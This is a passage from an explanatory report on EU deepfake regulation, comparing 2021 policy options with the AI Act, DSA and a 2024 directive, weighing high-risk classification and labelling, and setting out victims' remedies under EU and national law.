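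The Digital Omnibus on AI does not amend the GDPR. The Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in a separate bill in November 2025. The Omnibus does allow companies to process sensitive data, under strict conditions, to find and correct bias in AI systems, but that has little to do with deepfakes.

### The 2021 options compared with the law

| Option in the 2021 study | Law in December 2026 | Result |
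|---|---|---|
| Providers build labelling into their software | Machine-readable marking, AI Act Article 50(2) | Adopted |
| Narrower exceptions for art and satire | Disclosure still required, in a lighter form | Adopted |
| Ban on particular uses, such as non-consensual pornography | Nudifier ban; 2024 directive, due in national law by June 2027 | Adopted |
| Standard label | Voluntary code of practice | Partly adopted |
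| Platforms detect and label deepfakes | One possible measure for the largest platforms, DSA Article 35(1)(k) | Partly adopted |
| Removal after reports from victims or trusted flaggers | DSA procedure for illegal content; only trusted flaggers get priority | Partly adopted |
| Support for victims | Required by the 2024 directive for the offences it covers | Partly adopted |
| High-risk status for all deepfake technology | Transparency duties only | Not adopted |
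| Ban on deepfakes in political advertising | Disclosure only | Not adopted |
| Special GDPR protection for voice and facial data | No change in the AI omnibus | Not adopted |

The table cannot show that the study influenced the law. Trusted flaggers were already in the Commission's draft DSA of December 2020, seven months before the study came out. The European Parliament and Council justify the nudifier ban by a later development, the widespread use of such apps since the AI Act's adoption. By 2021, many others were also calling for providers to add labels. Lawmakers adopted the options that regulate particular uses or add transparency, but not those that would have restricted the technology as a whole.

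### Should deepfake systems count as high-risk?

The argument for classifying deepfake systems as high-risk is that deepfakes can violate fundamental rights as seriously as some uses already on the high-risk list, and that marking a file as AI-generated does not prevent these violations. A provider that had to assess its system in advance might notice that people could use it to make fake nude images of their colleagues.

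The AI Act, however, mostly assigns high-risk status by a system's purpose, and a video generator can serve almost any purpose. Some of the duties that come with that status would also do little against deepfakes. Human oversight, for example, is meant to catch a system's mistakes, but a system that produces a malicious deepfake is working as its user intended.

The nudifier ban further weakens the case for high-risk status, because it already obliges providers to guard against the worst foreseeable abuse. High-risk duties would also have applied later, since the omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, while the ban and the marking duty already apply. The case for high-risk status remains stronger for fraud and political deception, where providers have no comparable duty to prevent misuse and only have to mark what their systems produce.

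### Can labels work?

Critics say that labels are easy to remove. Anyone can strip the attached record of a video's origin by taking a screenshot or converting the file. A watermark hidden in the picture lasts longer, but a skilled user can damage it or run an open-source model with the marking switched off. Defenders can reply that most people will not bother, and that platforms can automatically label whatever still carries a mark. This is a good argument for the many careless fakes on social media, but it does not help against a planned attack. If marks become common, viewers may also start to mistake unmarked fakes for genuine recordings.

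The objection that malicious users will not label their deepfakes is only partly outdated. Providers must now mark the output whatever the user wants, and the AI Act also applies to foreign companies that offer their systems in the EU. But collecting a fine from an anonymous operator abroad is hard, as Karaboga foresaw, and authorities still need a way to find unmarked deepfakes. Förster, Deck and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Level Strategy for Deepfake Content Moderation under EU Regulation*, pointed to a lack of industry and enforcement standards for marking and labelling. The code of practice may supply some of the industry standards, but because it is voluntary, it can do little about enforcement.

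Advertisers have the opposite complaint. In *Abwägende und praxistaugliche Auslegung sowie Anwendung der Transparenzpflicht für Deepfakes* (2025), the German industry association ZAW fears that the duty to disclose will reach too far and wants the authorities to interpret it according to its purpose. ZAW has a commercial interest in fewer labels, but the concern is reasonable. The AI Act's definition of a deepfake includes places and objects, so a car advertisement with a realistic AI-generated version of an actual street might need a label. If too many harmless images carry labels, people may stop noticing the labels on harmful ones.

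### What victims can do

Under the AI Act, victims can complain to the authority that supervises AI systems, which may fine the provider, but they have no right to compensation or to have a video deleted. The European Parliament and Council leave compensation and deletion to national law, stating that the new ban does not affect the remedies people have there to protect their image, privacy and dignity. Victims can also use the GDPR and the DSA's reporting procedure. The journalist would thus have several options, but she would have to pursue most of them herself.

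National laws can make those routes more effective, because the DSA relies on other laws to define illegal content. Once a country prohibits a type of deepfake, people can report it to platforms as illegal. In 2025 Italy introduced a prison sentence of one to five years for anyone who causes a person unjust harm by spreading AI-made or AI-altered images, video or voices of them without their consent, if the material could pass as genuine. The offence also covers non-sexual content. Police and prosecutors handle the investigation, and they have a better chance than a private person of identifying an anonymous maker.

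Denmark's government instead proposed using copyright law in 2025 to give people a right over realistic digital imitations of their face, voice and body, with exceptions for satire and parody. Under such a rule, the journalist could demand that a platform remove the video because it imitates her without consent. She would not have to prove that it damaged her reputation, or know who made it.
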